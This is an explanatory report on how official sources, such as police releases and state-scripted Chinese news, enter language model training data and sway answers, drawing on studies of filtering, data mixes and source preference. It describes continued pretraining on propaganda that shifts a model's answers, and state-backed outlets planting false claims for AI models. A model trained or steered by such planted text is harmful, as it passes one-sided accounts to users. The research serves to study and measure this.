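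Style and subject made more difference. Among 10,000 opinion pieces, those that used "I", "we" or "you" scored 5 points lower, and pieces twice as long scored 9 points higher. Pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than pieces about food. An eyewitness post written in the first person would therefore score slightly lower for its pronouns, but greater length and a political subject might offset that.

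Gururangan and colleagues also scored about 17,600 articles from news outlets with high and low ratings for factual accuracy, and found no significant difference in scores between the two groups. A filter can therefore give high scores to prose that looks like journalism without favouring accurate journalism.

Wettig and colleagues measured how two newer filters change the mix of formats. To build the FineWeb-Edu filter, developers asked a language model to rate pages for educational value and trained a small model to predict the ratings. The DCLM filter selects text that resembles a reference collection, mostly conversations with GPT-4. The table gives each format's share of the text before and after filtering. Its last column shows a mix chosen to improve scores on two benchmarks.

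| Format | Before filtering | After FineWeb-Edu | After DCLM | Mix for two benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 9.0% | 6.7% | 3.9% | 3.1% |
| Organisations' news | 3.4% | 2.6% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Personal blogs | 22.9% | 16.2% | 26.0% | 19.7% |
| Comment sections | 8.3% | 4.4% | 12.4% | 6.2% |
| Knowledge articles | 3.6% | 15.2% | 6.9% | 6.2% |

Each filter kept about 30 billion of the 200 billion tokens, so the shares also show how much of each format survived. FineWeb-Edu kept about 11% of the text in each of personal blogs, news articles and organisations' news. DCLM kept about 17% of the blog text, between 6% and 7% of the news articles, and less than 3% of organisations' news. At these average rates, the passer-by's post would be about as likely to be kept as the police release under FineWeb-Edu, and roughly six times as likely under DCLM.

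Quality filtering is the only step at which anyone has compared press releases and personal posts directly, and contrary to what one might expect, the filters did not favour official text. But the averages cover every subject, so they group police releases with product announcements and witnesses' posts with holiday diaries. A filter might treat writing about a shooting differently.

FineWeb-Edu's biggest change was to more than quadruple the share of knowledge articles, which are neutral, encyclopaedia-style pages from moderated or reputable sites. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, tested whether style alone could raise a page's score. They had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in Wikipedia's style while keeping the information the same. The average FineWeb-Edu score, on a scale of 0 to 5, rose from 1.19 to 1.49. Scores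 from two Nvidia filters rose slightly more. Depending on the filter, between 5% and 7% of the pages went from rejected to accepted.

Police press releases already use the third person and an impersonal tone, so they may need less rewriting than a witness's story to read like an encyclopaedia entry. The experiment didn't compare the two, and the equal survival rates under FineWeb-Edu suggest that any advantage is small or that something else offsets it.

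At least some current filters also do not score pages for accuracy. *CuraWeb* (2026) describes a filter that scores each page for writing, coherence, completeness and safety, and removes pages that fall short on any one. The filter cut a corpus from 34.2 billion documents to 23.2 billion. A well-written false statement from either a police department or its critics could pass all four tests.

### Mixing the sources

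Developers can change the proportions of the remaining text by repeating some sources and cutting others. The Pile, an open corpus from 2020, includes its copy of Wikipedia three times.

Wettig and colleagues looked for the mix of formats that would best prepare a model for two standard tests, one of general knowledge and one of everyday common sense. They trained 512 small models on random mixes and used the results to predict a better one. The predicted mix, shown in the last column of the table, has more tutorials and academic writing. It cuts organisations' news by more than four-fifths and news articles by about two-thirds, but personal blogs by only a seventh.

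The tests measure knowledge of science and household tasks, so data mixes chosen to score well on them contain less news of any kind. A developer who optimises for such tests may reduce the amount of official text without considering contested events. The predictions are based on very small models, and Wettig and colleagues warn that they may not hold for large ones. Commercial developers' data mixes matter more for the chatbots people use, but they are mostly unknown.

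Giving Wikipedia extra weight can indirectly favor institutional accounts, because its rules tell editors to rely on published sources, such as newspapers and official reports, and to avoid personal blogs. If the Port Ellery shooting gets an article, it will probably cite the police and the local paper, and mention the passer-by only if a reporter interviewed her. The extra weight on that article could then reduce the relative weight of her version, even though her blog post passed every filter.

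### Early accounts and training cutoffs

Police usually speak within hours, but an official inquiry may take months or years. A corpus that ends in between has the first account but not the inquiry's findings. For example, a corpus that stopped at the end of 2014 would contain the first accounts of Michael Brown's death but not the federal report of March 2015. That cutoff would have left out evidence for the official side, because the report undercut the witnesses who described a surrender. An early cutoff would have mattered less for George Floyd's death, because the bystander's video was public within a day.

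The date a developer gives for the end of a model's training data, its stated cutoff, doesn't show which version of events dominates that data. Cheng and colleagues collected monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from 2016 to 2023 and measured how well various models predicted each version. The month whose versions a model predicts best is its "effective cutoff" for Wikipedia.

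Several models best predicted versions of Wikipedia articles from well before their stated cutoff date. The RedPajama models trained on a March 2023 copy of Wikipedia but best predicted versions from mid-2019. This was because more than 80% of the Wikipedia articles in their training data were versions from before 2023, many of them copies on other websites that crawlers had picked up over the years. New crawls contain a lot of old text, and the software that removes duplicates often fails to recognise two versions of one article as the same.

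The same thing could happen to an article about a shooting. Editors may correct it after an inquiry publishes its findings, but copies of the first week's version can stay on other sites, and each new crawl may collect them again. Cheng and colleagues studied whole articles, not disputed claims, so we don't know how often a model learns an outdated account this way. This possibility complicates the rule that an answer should be judged by the evidence available at the time. The training data of a model with a stated cutoff of 2023 may include the inquiry's findings, but in far fewer copies than the earlier account.

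## What happens when a model is trained on government-scripted news

Official text gets into training data, but that doesn't prove it changes a model's answers. To test whether it does, researchers need official text they can recognise wherever it appears, and a way to compare a model trained on it with one that wasn't. China is a useful case because the Communist Party's Publicity Department sends newspapers scripts to print, so researchers can trace the same government-written sentences across many newspapers.

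In *State media control influences large language models* (Nature, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues searched a training corpus for this wording and looked for its effects on models' answers. They studied *state-coordinated media*, which is news text that a government scripts or curates. They collected 530,694 newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022 that members of the team had earlier traced to central government scripts, and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches "Xi Jinping Thought" and carries approved news.

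The researchers changed a model's training data and measured the result in only one of the paper's six studies. In another, they searched an open corpus for official text, and in the other four they looked for signs that commercial models had learned from such text.

### Government wording in a Chinese corpus

The team searched the Chinese portion of CulturaX, an open corpus made from Common Crawl, for text that overlapped with the state-coordinated articles. This portion has about 189 million documents. They scored the overlap from 0 to 1 based on shared runs of five words, and counted a score of 0.2 or more as a match. Two assistants checked a sample of pairs. Among the pairs scoring just above the cut-off, one judged that 85.6% involved copying and the other 94.8%.

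About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese text. The rate was similar for pages that mentioned football or the weather, but for pages that mentioned political leaders and institutions it ranged from 3.28% to 23.98%, depending on the keyword. Official text can therefore be a small part of a corpus and still make up a large part of the training data on one subject.

Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news website. The true share is probably higher because the researchers' list of such sites was incomplete, but the sites with the most matches included those of a biotech company and a machine manufacturer. A developer who blocked every state news site would still collect much of this text.

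Most of the matching pages shared a few passages with an official article rather than reprinting it, often because the page combined several items or because the official phrases had become the standard way to write about the party. This probably helps explain how the text survived in CulturaX, whose makers had already removed duplicates. A match does not by itself show that a page agrees with the official text, because a page that quoted a slogan to criticise it could also match.

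One of Nature's referees asked for a comparison to put the 1.64% in context. Waight and colleagues answered that it was about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. They repeat this figure in *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* (2026), their summary for the political science site Good Authority. However, the figure compares official passages found anywhere on the web with pages hosted at Wikipedia's own address. When the researchers searched for Wikipedia's text in the same way as the official text, the ratio fell to about 12, which is fairer and still large.

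### Phrases that commercial models can complete

Nobody outside OpenAI and Anthropic can search those companies' training data like this, so the team tested what their models had memorised. They selected 1,000 twenty-word phrases that best distinguished state-coordinated articles from other Chinese web text, and 1,000 typical of the other text. They gave each model the first ten words of each phrase and compared its ending with the real one. They counted a phrase as memorised if fewer than about 40% of the characters had to change to turn the model's ending into the real one.

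Five models from the GPT and Claude families completed between 3% and almost 10% of the official phrases. These rates were at least as high as those for ordinary web phrases. Under a stricter limit of 20%, the models still completed about half as many official phrases as before.

A model might complete a political slogan just because its ending is predictable. To check this, the researchers estimated the entropy of each opening, H = −Σ p(x) log p(x), where p(x) is the share of cases in which the opening continues with ending x. Entropy is zero when only one ending is possible and rises as the ending becomes harder to guess. Median entropy was 0.836 for the official phrases and 0.002 for the ordinary ones, many of which were boilerplate, such as notices that reposting an article doesn't imply endorsement. The models completed the official phrases at least as often as the ordinary ones, even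 though the official phrases were harder to guess.

The models' ability to complete official phrases is good evidence that they had seen official wording during training. It doesn't show how much they had seen, because the researchers chose the phrases a model would be most likely to memorise. The models could also have learned a slogan from pages other than state news. The researchers therefore tried three-sentence passages chosen at random from widely printed scripts, and the models reproduced some of those as well. But a model that can complete a slogan will not necessarily agree with it when answering a question.

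### Adding scripted news to a model

To test the effect on answers, the researchers took Llama 2 13b, a model from Meta that anyone can download and train further. It had read very little Chinese. They continued its pretraining on Chinese documents, making three versions that each read a different kind of text:

- newspaper articles that the government had scripted
- other articles from state-controlled newspapers, matched to the scripted ones by topic, year and length
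- general web pages from CulturaX, without the state-coordinated text

The team trained each version on 64,000 documents and saved a copy after every 6,400. They then trained all the copies, and the original model, on the same 6,706 instruction-following examples, most of them in English. They asked each model 144 questions about China in Chinese, and GPT-4o judged whether each copy's answer was more favourable to China than the original model's. If the documents had made no difference, GPT-4o would have picked the copy's answer about half the time.

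After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time. The other two kinds of text also made answers more favourable, but by less. The table paraphrases example answers in the paper and its supplement from each version of the model after training on all 64,000 documents.

| Extra reading | Is China an autocracy? | Are its local elections fair and just? |
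|---|---|---|
| None | Yes, the central government holds power | To a certain extent |
| Scripted news | No, it is a democracy, and its socialist system reflects the people's will | Yes, and the government severely punishes misconduct |
| Other state-controlled news | No, its system is a hybrid | Yes, but the government has to approve candidates and may influence results |
| General web text | Yes, and the Communist Party leads the government | Yes, under a multi-party system |

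On elections, the version trained on general web text was less critical than the one trained on unscripted state news. Individual answers vary, so the result over 144 questions is more reliable than any single example. The win rate measures how often an answer became more favourable, not by how much. When GPT-4o instead judged each answer separately as positive or not, scripted news again had the largest effect.

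The comparison between scripted and other state-controlled news is the most informative part of the experiment because both sets were in Chinese, came from controlled newspapers and covered similar topics in the same years. Training on more Chinese text, or more Chinese news, therefore can't explain why the scripted articles had more effect. The topic categories were broad, though ("business and finance" was one), so the scripted articles may still have covered somewhat different events.

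The effect was strongest for questions in Chinese. It carried over to questions in Japanese and, less strongly, Korean, which share some written characters with Chinese and therefore some of the tokens a model processes. English answers shifted too, but less.

One anonymous referee, whose report Nature published with the paper, thought this result was unsurprising and unrepresentative. The referee argued that commercial models are trained on enormous corpora that mix government text with neutral and opposing text, while this fairly small model was trained on almost nothing but propaganda at the end. Waight and colleagues replied that official text is not a small fraction of web text about Chinese leaders, and that two of their three sets contained no scripted news. They also pointed out that the instruction training came after the Chinese documents. But they accepted that nobody outside the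 companies can reproduce commercial training, and they warn in the paper that text that comes late in training tends to influence models more.

One of the team's own checks supports the referee's caution, because the scripted news had a smaller effect when they translated the instruction examples into Chinese. Commercial developers do far more post-training, in many languages, which might weaken the effect further. The team found the same pattern in a newer model, Llama 3.1, so the result doesn't depend on one model. But the figure of almost 80% can't be used as an estimate for ChatGPT or Claude.

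The experiment is also limited as evidence about contested events, because none of the three versions was trained on a controlled mixture of official and critical accounts of the same subject. It shows that adding one side's text changes the answers, but not how much of the other side's text would change them back.

### The same question in Chinese and English

If commercial models learned from state-coordinated media in the same way, their answers should be more favourable to China in Chinese than in English. To test this, the team asked GPT-3.5 questions such as whether Xi Jinping is a dictator and whether the National People's Congress is a "rubber stamp", once in each language. They translated the answers into the same language, and nine research assistants chose the more favourable answer in each pair without knowing which language it was originally in.

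The assistants chose the answer to the Chinese-language question 75.3% of the time when the question was about China. For questions about other countries and their leaders, the figure was 52.8%, close to chance. The researchers registered the questions and design in advance, so they could not have picked the questions that gave the best result.

The study then used language models as judges to compare more models on a longer list of questions. Claude 3 Sonnet's answers were more favourable in Chinese 68.8% of the time, compared with 88.2% for the larger Claude 3 Opus. GPT-3.5's were more favourable in Chinese 72.6% of the time and GPT-4o's 84.0%. The larger models therefore showed a bigger difference between languages. A check against human ratings suggested that errors by the judging models had little effect on these results.

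Some models' answers were also more favourable to Russia and North Korea in Chinese. This is consistent with influence from Chinese state media, which often defends friendly governments, but also with a general difference in opinion between Chinese and English writers.

That alternative is the main difficulty with the comparison. People who write in Chinese may view China more favourably for reasons unrelated to scripts, and English coverage of China may be unusually critical. A developer's post-training may also work differently in the two languages. Waight and colleagues recognise that their main task is to separate state influence from the general tone of Chinese text. The Llama experiment helps, because scripted news affected the model more than other Chinese text did. The language comparison can't separate the two on its own, and it can't show which of the two answers is closer to the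 truth.

The same referee objected that earlier studies had already found such differences between languages. The authors agreed that those studies were consistent with this part of their work, but said their contribution was to connect the differences to state media in the training data. They also argued that the result was not obvious. A model uses many of the same parameters for every language, and training that changes its behaviour in one language can also change it in others, so post-training in English might have removed the differences.

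The researchers had written the earlier questions themselves, so they tested whether the pattern appears in ordinary use. They took 822 Chinese prompts that mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. A referee worried that people who donate their conversations are unusual, so they added 130 questions from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. All four models again gave more favourable answers in Chinese.

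In a hand-coded sample of 98 Chinese WildChat conversations about Chinese politics, users asked the model to write something, such as an essay or a work document, in 46 and asked for information or an opinion in 29. Some of the questions were loaded. One user, for example, asked why Chongqing was the safest city in China. Part of the favourable tone that users see may therefore come from their own requests, but this can't explain the difference between languages, because the researchers translated the same prompts.

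### Press freedom in 37 countries

China might be a special case, so the researchers looked for the same pattern elsewhere. They chose 37 countries, such as Vietnam, Poland and Denmark, each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of its national language. One government's media policy can therefore affect much of the text in that language. The researchers asked GPT and Claude models 4,941 questions about the countries, their institutions and their leaders, in English and in the national language. They compared the answers with each country's score on the World Press Freedom Index, compiled by Reporters Without Borders.

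When asked about countries with less press freedom, models tended to answer more favourably in the national language than in English. For the freest countries, answers in the national language were about as favourable as those in English, or slightly less so. The trend did not appear when the researchers asked about the United States instead, so models don't simply answer more favourably about every country when using the languages of less free ones.

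English coverage of authoritarian governments could still be unusually harsh, which would make answers in the national language look favourable by comparison. The team repeated part of the audit with Spanish and Chinese in place of English, and the pattern held except when Claude Sonnet was tested against Chinese. The pattern also held with other measures of media freedom.

The trend was weaker for questions about leaders than for questions about countries and institutions. The authors suggest this is because Claude avoids judging political figures. Another possible reason is that about half of the leaders they asked about belonged to the opposition, so a favourable answer about a leader did not always favour the government.

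This study can't establish a cause, because countries with little press freedom differ from free ones in many other ways, including wealth and how much people write online. The study does show that the pattern found in China is widespread, but the explanation for that pattern rests mostly on evidence from China.

By the time the paper appeared in May 2026, companies had essentially retired all the commercial models in it, so the team repeated the audits on newer ones. Good Authority shows the same relationship with press freedom across 38 countries for GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's latest model. Messing (2026), a coauthor of the paper, reports a correlation of −0.89 for current models. A correlation this strong means that the countries' results closely track their press freedom scores, but it doesn't measure how large the difference between the two languages is.

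All the newer models also produced more favourable text about Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. They completed memorised phrases from both official text and ordinary web text far more often than the older models did, so this may only mean that newer models memorise more text of all kinds.

DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, was the most favourable to China of nine models in both languages. Messing reports that it used official phrases such as "whole-process people's democracy" even in English. When a model is that favourable in both languages, comparing its answers across them reveals little, and its developer's choices become a likelier explanation for the favourable answers. For the American models, the difference between languages remained despite newer versions and two more years of safety work.

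### Three conditions, and a test on vaccine schedules

Waight and colleagues think that governments are only one kind of institution that could influence models in this way. They expect the influence to be strongest under three conditions:

1. The institution produces a large amount of a particular kind of text.
2. It phrases its key ideas consistently, so that a model easily picks them up.
3. The language is scarce in training data and used mostly in the institution's own country.

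These conditions are a hypothesis drawn from the Chinese case. China's government meets the first two by scripting news. It strengthens the first by censoring rivals, which raises the government's share of the remaining text. It also keeps its news free to read, while many independent newspapers charge readers or block crawlers. The third condition fits less well because Chinese is not a rare language, though about 71% of its speakers live in mainland China.

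None of the conditions requires a government to be thinking about AI. In Good Authority, the authors write that they have no evidence that governments have deliberately tried to influence models. But in *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda* (2026), Hendrix quotes McKenzie Sadeghi of NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, warning that state-backed outlets already imitate real news sites mainly to get false claims into AI models.

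The team tested their hypothesis on childhood vaccination schedules. Health ministries publish these in standard wording and many other bodies repeat them, but the schedules differ between countries. The researchers collected 1,128 recommendations from 59 countries, each giving the age for one dose of one vaccine. They asked GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude Opus, in each country's main language, at what age in months a child should get that dose.

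The models mostly gave the American answer. GPT-4 matched the US schedule 77.8% of the time, GPT-4o 68.8% and Opus 64.8%. Many countries use the same timing as the United States, but for doses where a country's advice differed, the models still gave the American age between 50.8% and 68.8% of the time.

The models were more likely to give the local ministry's answer when a language's speakers were concentrated in one country. GPT-4o's estimated rate of doing so rose from about 8% when 60% of the speakers lived in that country to 16.8% when 98% did. This supports the third condition, but the effect is small.

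A Croatian speaker probably wants the Croatian schedule, but the question didn't specify a country, so a model that gives the world's most common schedule has not clearly made a mistake. The American schedule may also have prevailed because so many countries share it, not because of anything American institutions wrote. Still, this is the only part of the paper that tests a fact instead of an opinion, and it suggests that a national institution's influence can be weak when a different answer is more widely published.

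### Police and company statements in English

The result matters for disputes over a police shooting or an industrial accident only if it carries over to countries where officials can't silence other accounts. A post on the blog flyingpenguin (2026) argues that the paper's criteria apply just as well to American narratives in English, such as the story of George Washington. Popular national histories do repeat the same account, but historians who reject it also publish in English, and models can be trained on their work.

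Police and company statements meet the paper's conditions only in part. Their share of the text depends on the case. Statements by organisations of every kind make up a few percent of a whole English corpus, but the official share in China was also small overall and much larger on particular subjects. Suppose that ten web pages mention the invented shooting in Port Ellery: the police release, six short news items based on it, two reports that also quote passers-by, and one passer-by's blog. Seven of the ten give only the police version, although nobody censored anything. By contrast, most pages about George Floyd's death do not give only the police version.

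The official version should therefore have its greatest advantage in cases that few people wrote about. This prediction follows from the volume condition, but the paper doesn't test it. Companies may benefit less often than police, since most press releases that get any coverage appear in only one outlet. But a large company that publishes on one subject for years, such as the safety of its own product, could write a considerable share of the text about it.

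Police wording is repeated more consistently than the facts of any one case. "Officer-involved shooting" appears in reports of thousands of incidents, whereas the claim that a particular driver accelerated may appear in ten documents. A model could easily learn the phrase without retaining anything about the driver. When asked about an incident it has learned little about, it might fall back on the usual story, in which a suspect threatens an officer and the officer fires. If so, police statements would influence the wording and general outline of answers more than specific claims. This is plausible, but the Chinese experiments did not measure it.

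English fails the third condition because it is the best-represented language in most training data, and no single government or police force dominates what people write in it. A witness in Port Ellery competes with a police department for attention, but no ministry deletes her post. For countries with a free press, models showed little or no extra sympathy for the government in the national language, though this may not settle the matter.

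However, those results can't rule out deference to officials in open societies, because the researchers measured the difference in bias between two languages. If a model favoured the police equally in Danish and in English, that difference would be zero. The method would miss any bias common to both languages, including a general habit of trusting institutions learned from news reports everywhere.

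Another obstacle is that none of the researchers' own questions asks what happened at a particular time and place. They ask whether a leader is good, whether a parliament represents the people, or whether a country is a democracy. A model could become more favourable to China's government in general and still report the known facts of a particular protest or accident. So even for China, any effect on accounts of contested events has to be inferred from the effect on opinions about institutions.

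A more direct test would adapt the Llama experiment by training copies of one base model on police statements, on independent reports of the same incidents, and on mixtures of the two in different proportions. Researchers could then ask each copy neutral questions about those incidents and about others that none of the copies had read about. The answers would show how many independent reports it takes to offset a police statement about the familiar incidents, and whether a model also learns to favor police accounts in general. To address the referee's objection, the researchers would have to spread these documents through a long training run instead of putting them at the end.

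## Which sources models believe when accounts conflict

A chatbot with live search doesn't have to rely on what it learned in training. If a user asks about the invented shooting in Port Ellery, it can fetch the police release, the local paper's report and the passer-by's blog post. These accounts conflict, and each comes from a named source. The chatbot's answer depends on which pages the search returns and how much weight the model gives each source. Researchers have studied this weighting in controlled experiments and counted which sources commercial chatbots cite.

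### Two tables and one question

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open-weight models (which anyone can download) pairs of conflicting descriptions of fictional people, buildings, events and other things. Because the subjects were fictional, the models could not have learned the answers from their training data. The researchers created 7,440 conflicting pairs from 373 entities by changing one detail at a time, such as a date of birth or a building's capacity. When no source was named, the models chose the altered details about as often as the original ones, so the two versions were about equally plausible.

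Each description was a plain table, because writing style can also make a claim more convincing. Above each table stood the name of an invented source of one of four types:

- a government agency, such as the "Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights"
- a newspaper, such as the "Hearthview District Daily Sun"
- a person with a common American name
- a social media user, such as "@GrantedMortal7505"

The model then had to answer a question, such as when Sarah Kim was born, with the letter A or B. Instead of having the model write an answer, the researchers read off the probability it gave to each letter. They define the source preference for a pair as:

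SP = P(A with sources named) − P(A with no sources named)

P(A) is the model's raw probability for A divided by the sum of its raw probabilities for A and B, so the probabilities of the two options add up to 1.

Here is an example with invented numbers. In Table A, the car in Port Ellery was moving, and in Table B it was standing still. With no sources named, the model gives A a raw probability of 0.44 and B 0.36, so P(A) = 0.44 / (0.44 + 0.36) = 0.55. The researchers then label Table A "Port Ellery Police Department" and Table B with a passer-by's name, and P(A) rises to 0.80. The source preference is 0.80 − 0.55 = 0.25, or 25 percentage points in favour of the police.

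Many models also favour a table because of its position, so the researchers repeated every test with the tables in reverse order. Suppose the police claim comes second and its probability rises from 0.35 to 0.65 when the sources are named. The source preference in that order is 0.30, and averaging it with the 0.25 from the other order gives 0.275. Subtracting the probability measured before the sources are named removes most of the effect of position.

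The score measures how much the source names change the probability of an answer, not which answer the model favors. If the probability of the police claim had risen from 0.20 to 0.45, the source preference would again be 0.25, but the model would still be more likely to say that the car was standing still. Zero is not necessarily the ideal score, because a person who knows that registries keep birth records has a good reason to trust a registry over a stranger.

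### Government agencies first, individuals last

All 13 models favoured a claim with any source over a claim marked "No source available". When both claims had sources, 11 of the 13 ranked both institutional types (government agencies and newspapers) above both individual types (people and social media users). Schuster and colleagues combined the models' rankings into one, which put government agencies first, then newspapers, then individuals. When they reworded the prompt in three ways, between 9 and 11 models still ranked both institutional types above both individual types, and the combined ranking stayed the same.

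Every model also tended to favour newspapers with a larger circulation and social media users with more followers. The effect disappeared when the researchers presented the circulation figure as an article ID, so the models weren't just responding to big numbers. Personal details mattered much less. Most models slightly favoured women, older people and people with academic titles, as well as newspapers from the same place as the subject. In Port Ellery, the local paper might gain a little from being local, while a passer-by with 40 followers would have two disadvantages.

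The tables don't show which version is right, so a careful reader would decline to choose. The researchers therefore added a third option, "Can't be answered". When sources were named, seven of the 13 models gave this option an average probability below 4%, while four models, each with at least 14 billion parameters, gave it more than 40%. The ranking of sources stayed the same for 11 of the 13 models. A model can therefore give "Can't be answered" a high probability and still lean towards the government agency when it picks a version.

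A model can rank sources consistently and still have only a small preference between them. For Gemma-3-4B, a small model from Google, having a source mattered far more than which type of source it was. Naming a government agency against a social media user moved the answer by only 3.4 points on average, while naming the agency against no source at all moved it by 29.6 points.

### Repetition can outweigh the source

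In the same experiment, repeating a claim often had more effect than attributing it to a government agency. The researchers set one government table against a claim from social media and gave the latter extra support in three ways. The table below shows how far each kind of support shifted source preference, on average, across the 13 models.

| Support for the social media claim | Average shift | Which claim models then favoured |
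|---|---|---|
| Two identical tables from two different users | 33.9 points | Social media |
| One table naming both users | 6.2 points | Government |
| Two identical tables from the same user | 30.0 points | Social media |

The models shifted a lot when the same user's table appeared twice, but only a little when a single table named two users. This is backwards, because a second user who agrees with the first adds at least some new evidence, while one user repeating a claim adds none. The models responded mainly to seeing the text again, which is weak evidence when the copies share an origin.

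In this design, the repeated claim always comes from the weaker source. After a real police shooting, the repeated account is more often the official one, so source type and repetition would push the answer in the same direction. But Schuster and colleagues repeated exact copies, so their figures don't show how much reworded versions of a police release would add to the effect.

Telling the models to assess the credibility of the sources and disregard simple repetition weakened the effect, but in most cases it didn't restore the original ranking. The largest Llama model was an exception. The researchers therefore tried further training on Gemma-3-4B. They kept one copy of the model fixed, as a teacher, and trained another copy, the student, to match it. The training minimised this penalty:

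L = 0.2 × D(teacher without repetition, student without repetition) + 0.8 × D(teacher without repetition, student with repetition)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The first term keeps the student's answers close to the original model's when nothing is repeated. The second term trains the student to give the same answer after seeing a table twice that the teacher gives after seeing it once.

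The researchers trained the model with only newspapers and people as sources, then tested it on government agencies and social media users. They also added the instruction to consider credibility. When a repeated claim with no source conflicted with a government claim, the effect of repetition fell from 45.9 points to 9.55, a cut of 79.2%. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government claim. When the repeated claim came from a social media user, the effect fell from 33.2 points to 7.2.

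In that last test, the preference for the government agency over the social media user also rose, from 3.4 points to 9.1. The increase is small, and either the training or the added instruction could have caused it. But the method may have a drawback, since a model that resists repeated rumours may also favour official sources slightly more. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether the official source is right. The 79.2% comes from one small model answering questions about tables, so it is weak evidence of how well the method would work in a commercial chatbot.

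### What the experiment leaves out

Schuster and colleagues used no real incidents, and in none of their conflicts did anyone accuse the institution of wrongdoing. They also matched the agencies to the subject. A civil registry would normally hold a record of someone's birth date, and it has nothing to gain from getting it wrong. The Port Ellery police, by contrast, have a stake in whether the car was moving, because the answer bears on whether their officer acted lawfully. The experiment therefore shows that models favor government sources on neutral facts, but not whether they also favor police on questions about police conduct.

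Models might not favour an institution's account of its own behaviour. Training data contains much text about official statements that turned out to be misleading, including the first police statement on George Floyd's death, and a model could have learned to discount such accounts. It could also apply its general ranking of sources anyway. Researchers could test this with the same method by attributing one table to a police department and the other to a witness, then comparing the model's answers about the officers' conduct with its answers about something neutral, such as the time of the call.

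Real accounts are also rarely equally plausible, and they are seldom presented as tables. A witness may describe details that only someone present could know, or may contradict the physical evidence, as some did in Ferguson. The models in the experiment had to answer with one letter, without reasoning first, and the largest had 72 billion parameters. A current commercial chatbot can reason at length and can attribute each claim to its source instead of choosing between accounts, as in the invented answer C about Port Ellery.

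The researchers don't say that models should follow the ranking they found. They think trusting institutions is generally good, but note that outside interests can capture institutions and that people from marginalised groups are sometimes more credible than official sources.

### The same story under another outlet's name

*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models, including two small GPT-4.1 models from OpenAI and open-weight models from Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek. In the controlled part of the study, each model played a news editor and chose which of two short articles on the same topic better met journalistic standards. A language model had generated the articles, which had equivalent content but different wording. The researchers attached the names of different real news organisations to the articles and varied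 their order. A model that judged only the text would have chosen each outlet about half the time.

Most of the models preferred some outlets to others. The larger models generally had stronger preferences, and models with strong preferences tended to rank the outlets similarly. The preferences also depended on the subject, at least for academic journals. When the models chose papers for a seminar, they picked a paper labelled as coming from the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time if it was about health, but only 19% of the time if it was about computer vision. This is sensible, and it suggests that a police department's name might carry more weight on some questions than on others. Subject had a weaker effect for news outlets, most of which cover many subjects.

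A source's name had less influence when the model didn't recognise it. GPT-4.1-Nano chose Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time under its full name, but only 53% under its handle on X. Follower counts had a less consistent effect than in Schuster and colleagues' experiment, and some models favoured accounts with fewer followers.

Asking a model which sources it trusts is a poor way to predict which ones it will believe when accounts conflict. Khan and colleagues found that the agreement between models' stated rankings and their choices varied widely. Schuster and colleagues compared models' stated preferences with the ones they had shown when resolving conflicts, and found that the two were opposite in 38 of 195 comparisons.

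#### Real articles with the labels swapped

Khan and colleagues then used real news articles from AllSides, a website that groups left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning coverage of the same event. For each of 3,855 events, the model read three articles and chose the one it judged to best meet journalistic standards. The researchers ran the test with the outlets' names hidden, shown, and swapped between articles.

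Showing the outlets' names substantially changed which articles the models chose, and swapping the names changed the choices again, even though the text stayed the same. An article from a right-leaning outlet did better when it carried the name of a left-leaning or centrist one, a result that also bears on political slant.

In another version, the prompt told the model to set aside preconceived notions about certain news sources and judge only the article. This did little to reduce the preference, and in some cases increased it. Instructions could change other choices. When GPT-4.1-Nano chose between sellers on Amazon, telling it to prioritise price raised the share of cases in which it picked the cheapest from 48.4% to 70%. Schuster and colleagues also found that telling models to consider credibility strengthened their original ranking of sources. It may be easier to give a model a new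 criterion than to stop it applying one it already has. If so, a chatbot may still consider who is speaking even when a user asks it not to.

All the news sources in Khan and colleagues' study were outlets, so it shows how models choose between versions of the mainstream account and doesn't test whether they believe a police department over a witness. The models were also choosing which article to publish, and they could pick the better-known outlet without believing its version of events.

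#### Two models from one base

Two of the 12 models started from the same base model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Meta trained one to follow instructions, and DeepSeek trained the other on answers written by its reasoning model, R1. The researchers calculated the percentage of comparisons that each outlet won, then the standard deviation of those percentages across outlets. A standard deviation of zero would mean the model chose every outlet equally often.

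| Sources compared | Meta's version | DeepSeek's version |
|---|---|---|
| American outlets of left, right and centre | 19.0 | 4.1 |
| American, European and Chinese outlets | 14.6 | 0.6 |
| Academic journals and conferences | 6.9 | 10.8 |

Meta's version strongly preferred some news outlets over others, while DeepSeek's had almost no preference. The two models share the same pretraining, so post-training can greatly change how much an outlet's name matters. DeepSeek's version still preferred some academic journals over others, so its training hadn't made it indifferent to sources in general. Khan and colleagues didn't test the base model, so it's unclear whether Meta's training created the preference for certain outlets or DeepSeek's removed one that was already there.

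The researchers tested one simple explanation based on pretraining data by searching ten large corpora for documents containing both an outlet's name and the phrase "journalistic standards". Fox News appeared in many such documents but ranked low with the models, while CNN and the BBC appeared in fewer and ranked high. The number of these documents therefore doesn't explain the ranking. What they say about each outlet might, but the count didn't measure that.

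### What live search puts in front of a model

A model's preference for official sources only matters if its search returns one, and the model can't weigh a witness's post that the search doesn't find. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) is the broadest academic count of the sources that search models cite. It covers 366,087 citations from conversations users had between March and May 2025 with 12 models made by OpenAI, Google and Perplexity. News outlets received 9% of the citations and social media platforms about 10%. About 60% went to sites that Yang didn't classify. Most users were asking about subjects such as technology, sport and entertainment.

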